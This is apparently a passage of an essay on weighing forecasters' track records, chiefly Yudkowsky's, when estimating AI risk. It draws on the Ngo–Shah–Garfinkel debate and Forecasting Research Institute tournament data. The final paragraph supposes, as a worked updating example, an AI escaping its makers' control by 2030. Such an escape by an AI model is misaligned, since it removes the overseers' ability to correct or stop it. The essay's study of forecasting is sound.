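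Ngo thought this undervalued originality. In his view, a few people produce most of the important new ideas, and those ideas look easier to find in hindsight than they were. Many people can now follow the arguments for AI risk, but most of them would have said many foolish things while trying to come up with those arguments. He also complained that counting mistakes favors people who say little, since a researcher who never makes a large claim can't be badly wrong.

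Some forecasters report what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust it towards what their colleagues think. The second group will sound more moderate and may well be better calibrated. Ngo feared that if readers trusted only that group, everyone would end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring, and original thinkers would lose their influence. Readers can avoid much of this problem by asking forecasters for both their own estimate and the adjusted one.

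Garfinkel replied that people also need good probabilities. He said most people in effective altruism already took AI risk seriously, so the main remaining question was whether the risk was nearer to 5% or 99%. He later conceded that his post had done little to weigh Yudkowsky's long experience against Yudkowsky's mistakes, and that its central claim therefore lacked support.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but doubted that this often affected what anyone should do. If Yudkowsky's probabilities for his biggest claims were twice what they should be, that would be a huge error by a forecaster's standards, but it would rarely change the decision on an AI safety grant, because other uncertainties about the grant are larger. Another commenter disagreed, citing nuclear policy, where every available strategy might itself lead to war and a factor of two can decide whether a strategy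 does more good than harm.

Shah accepted much of what Ngo said about researchers, whose job is to come up with new ideas. But for people who have to make decisions now, he thought Yudkowsky's numbers could change priorities by far more than a factor of two.

### Two calculations

Ngo considered a project to help Yudkowsky with his research. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind that research are true. If Yudkowsky thinks there is a 90% chance that they are true and Ngo thinks there is a 10% chance, a donor who switched from trusting only Ngo to trusting only Yudkowsky would value the project nine times as highly.

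But Ngo wasn't recommending complete trust. He proposed halving Yudkowsky's 90% to allow for overconfidence, then giving the result 30% of the weight and his own estimate the other 70%:

0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The estimate rises from 0.10 to about 0.21, which makes the project roughly twice as valuable. Ngo considered that a small change.

Shah's main example was pandemic prevention. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. At that figure, humanity survives AI in one case out of 10,000, so preventing pandemics is worth one ten-thousandth of what it would be without AI risk. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which reduces the value by less than half.

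Yudkowsky seemed to think most existing AI safety papers were useless, so Shah also guessed that the two men would differ more than fiftyfold on whether reading a typical set would help make someone an effective researcher. Ngo answered that a reader can't adopt one of Yudkowsky's opinions and ignore the related ones. Anyone who accepts his view that AI is the overwhelming danger should also consider his apparent view that money can do little about it.

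The 99.99% figure is doubtful too. Commenters suggested that it left out "miracles", meaning the chance that Yudkowsky's own claims were too pessimistic, and one guessed that his overall estimate was nearer 95%. Even an estimate of 95% would reduce the value of pandemic work to a twentieth.

The two calculations differ mainly because Shah's donor adopts Yudkowsky's number outright, while Ngo's donor lowers it and then gives it less than a third of the weight. The table shows cases between these two for a donor whose own estimate of the danger is 50%. The value of pandemic work is proportional to the chance that humanity survives AI.

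| Weight on Yudkowsky's estimate | Chance of survival if he says 99.99% | Chance of survival if he says 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 36.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 9.5% |
| All | 0.01% | 5% |

A donor who gives Yudkowsky 30% of the weight cuts the value of pandemic work by less than a third, whichever figure she uses. The enormous differences appear only if she defers to him almost completely. If she first halved his 99.99%, as Ngo's method suggests, the result would match her own 50%, and giving him weight wouldn't change her estimate.

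The effect of overconfidence also depends on which project is being judged. Halving a 99.99% chance of doom raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to about 50%, a 5,000-fold increase. Overconfidence by a factor of two can therefore matter little for a project that is useful if Yudkowsky is right, but determine whether to pursue one that is useful if he is wrong.

Ngo is right that partial deference prevents most of the extreme results. Shah replied that Garfinkel was writing for people who give a lot of weight to what Yudkowsky actually says, rather than to a corrected version. Ngo's method also needs the sort of record that Garfinkel had begun to collect, because a reader can't know whether to halve Yudkowsky's figures, divide them by ten or leave them alone without looking at how his past claims turned out.

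Shah also objected to treating the chance that someone is right as the value of acting on their advice. Suppose you put the chance that supporters of deworming children are right at 70%, and a friend puts it at 50%. By Ngo's method, your valuations of deworming would differ by a factor of only 1.4. But the two of you might also disagree enormously about how much good the medicine does.

### Comparing advice instead of probabilities

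In July 2022, Ngo published a fuller account, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He argued that when thinkers have very different pictures of the world, people should work out what each would advise and then combine the advice, rather than average the thinkers' beliefs.

One of his examples concerns a student thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser gives her a 90% chance of getting in but only a 10% chance of being glad she went. Another gives her a 5% chance of getting in and a 90% chance of being glad. Both think she should put her effort elsewhere, since the chance that she gets in and is glad is 9% according to the first and 4.5% according to the second. But if she averages their answers to each question, she gets a 47.5% chance of admission and a 50% chance of being glad. Multiplying these gives 24%, which is much higher than either adviser's own figure.

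Ngo suggests imagining a parliament in which each thinker has votes in proportion to how useful their advice has been. The members spend their votes on the decisions they care about most. Yudkowsky's representative might win control over what promising young AI safety researchers study, but wouldn't redirect all the money for pandemic research. With divisible resources such as a budget, each member can spend a share on what matters most to them.

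On this account, a track record of predictions is only a rough guide to the quality of someone's advice. An overconfident thinker may still rank the options correctly. Someone who dismisses every extreme claim will nearly always be right, but could miss the one opportunity that mattered. So Ngo would give more credit for predictions that were new and right in direction than for precise calibration. In the original exchange, he also imagined a version of Kurzweil who correctly saw that computing power drives AI but thought individuals couldn't affect the future. This Kurzweil's advice would be useless, even though he would deserve credit for his forecast.

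Ngo admits that advice is harder to score than predictions, because we usually follow only one piece of it and never find out how the rest would have worked. Two thinkers may also want opposite things, though he expects them to find a compromise in most real cases.

A commenter on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* wanted to extract the useful model behind Yudkowsky's opinions instead of treating him as a black box that produces predictions or advice. Ngo replied that this soon leads to contradictions. Christiano and most other researchers think AI can be made safe in ways that Yudkowsky's model rules out, and the two views are hard to combine into one consistent picture. But the practical steps the two sides recommend may hardly conflict.

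Shah thought the weights would still matter a great deal. Cutting one thinker's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the reader's resources. He and Ngo rated out of ten how closely various signs track the future benefit of trusting someone. These ratings are guesses, but they show where the two men differed.

| Sign | Shah | Ngo |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 3 for how reasonable they look overall | 3 for being right in direction, 2 for calibration |
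| A coherent view of the world | 2 among experts, perhaps 7 among the general public | 5 |
| Past advice | Better than beliefs if we could judge it, but that is extremely hard | Not that hard to judge in Yudkowsky's case |

Shah gave coherence little weight when comparing experts because people rarely count as experts without it. On past advice, Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky had led people to start work on AI safety much earlier. Shah agreed that this was good but noted that even charities struggle to estimate their own effects.

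Shah preferred to combine all the signs, and neither man wanted to choose advisers by their Brier scores. Avoiding the scores is sensible when most of the claims didn't include probabilities, though it makes favoritism easier.

### What a forecasting tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared people's short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risk. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

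The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
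| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a fairer ratio is closer to 3 to 1, the ratio from one typical question.

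The Olympiad row also allows a comparison with Yudkowsky, who gave a similar outcome a 16% chance in 2021. That is nearly twice the experts' figure and seven times the superforecasters', although both groups answered later and had more evidence. The comparison covers only one question, and the terms may have differed, but his forecast was better than that of a panel chosen partly for its accuracy.

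The experts' advantage didn't extend to green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone who concluded from the AI results that technology moves faster than forecasters expect, and adjusted the climate forecasts to match, would have made them worse.

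Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat "nothing changes", but it didn't beat "the trend continues".

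#### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. A reader who listened only to the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore have no clear reason to raise or lower her estimate of the danger from AI, even if short-term accuracy were an excellent guide to long-term accuracy.

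The result is weaker than it may sound, because luck can hide a real connection. If only a share R of the variation in people's scores reflects skill, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

Suppose more skillful forecasters worry more about AI, with a correlation of 0.4, but only a tenth of the variation in scores reflects skill. The observed correlation between scores and worry would then be about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in ten. The scores also covered many subjects besides AI, and scores for AI alone might have given a different result.

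For a separate report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither the superforecasters' good records on other subjects nor the experts' better forecasts of test scores can settle this disagreement.

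### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. Most of the panel's forecasts can't be scored yet, but the panel seems to have repeated the tournament's mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

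Opinions vary widely around the median. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to find out which members were most accurate on such questions and what else they believe. That is a better test than comparing experts with superforecasters, because people within each group disagree.

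The panel has also changed its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, when surveyed in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have a larger effect than they had expected nine months earlier.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters also underestimated AI progress in contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, in 2021 and again in a follow-up for 2023. It adds that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, although experts were closer in the institute's tournament. We therefore can't assume that experts will always be closer on AI.

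In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and his own forecasts were also too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This record helps someone planning which software to buy, but it is no reason to trust the same leaders when they say their products are safe.

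### What to adopt from a forecaster

Taking over somebody's questions risks little, so it requires the least evidence. If a forecaster picked out one important subject before most people noticed it, and her reasons still make sense to a critical reader, her next subject is worth a few evenings, even if she got dates wrong and sounded overconfident. Yudkowsky's record easily justifies asking whether people will be able to control a machine much smarter than they are. A reader should move on if his later questions keep proving unproductive, or if other people have begun to ask them better.

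Adopting a forecaster's direction, which means moving your estimate towards hers without accepting her figure, requires more evidence. She should have differed from the consensus in the right direction several times, on similar questions, and for roughly the reasons she gave. By this standard, there is a good case for expecting AI to improve on tests faster than the median superforecaster predicts, because those medians have been too low in several studies since 2021. The case doesn't extend to hydrogen prices, and it extends only weakly to economic growth. It no longer holds if the medians start to come out too high.

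A forecaster's numbers are worth using only if she has given probabilities for dozens of similar questions over a similar period, was well calibrated, and beat a simple rule such as "the trend continues". Some people may meet this standard for next year's AI test scores, but nobody meets it for human extinction this century. For extinction, it is better to try several people's estimates and see whether the decision changes.

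Suppose a biologist would leave pandemic research for AI safety if she thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 10%. She would move if she accepted either the worried experts' 20% or Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and stay if she accepted the sceptics' 0.12%. She should therefore study the dispute between 0.12% and 20%, and needn't spend much time on whether the true figure is 20% or 99%, unless near-certainty would convince her that AI safety work was hopeless.

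She should also write down in advance what would change her mind. The 22 participants in the institute's smaller project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One question from the larger tournament is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will be some evidence of who understood the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

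Such plans can be checked for consistency, because your present estimate has to equal the average of your possible later estimates, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose the biologist puts the danger at 20% and thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI will escape its makers' control in some specified way by 2030. If she would lower her estimate to 15% without such an escape, she must raise it to 27.5% after one (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 20). If she would raise her estimate after an escape but never lower it without one, she should either raise it today or accept that the result would give her no evidence about the danger.
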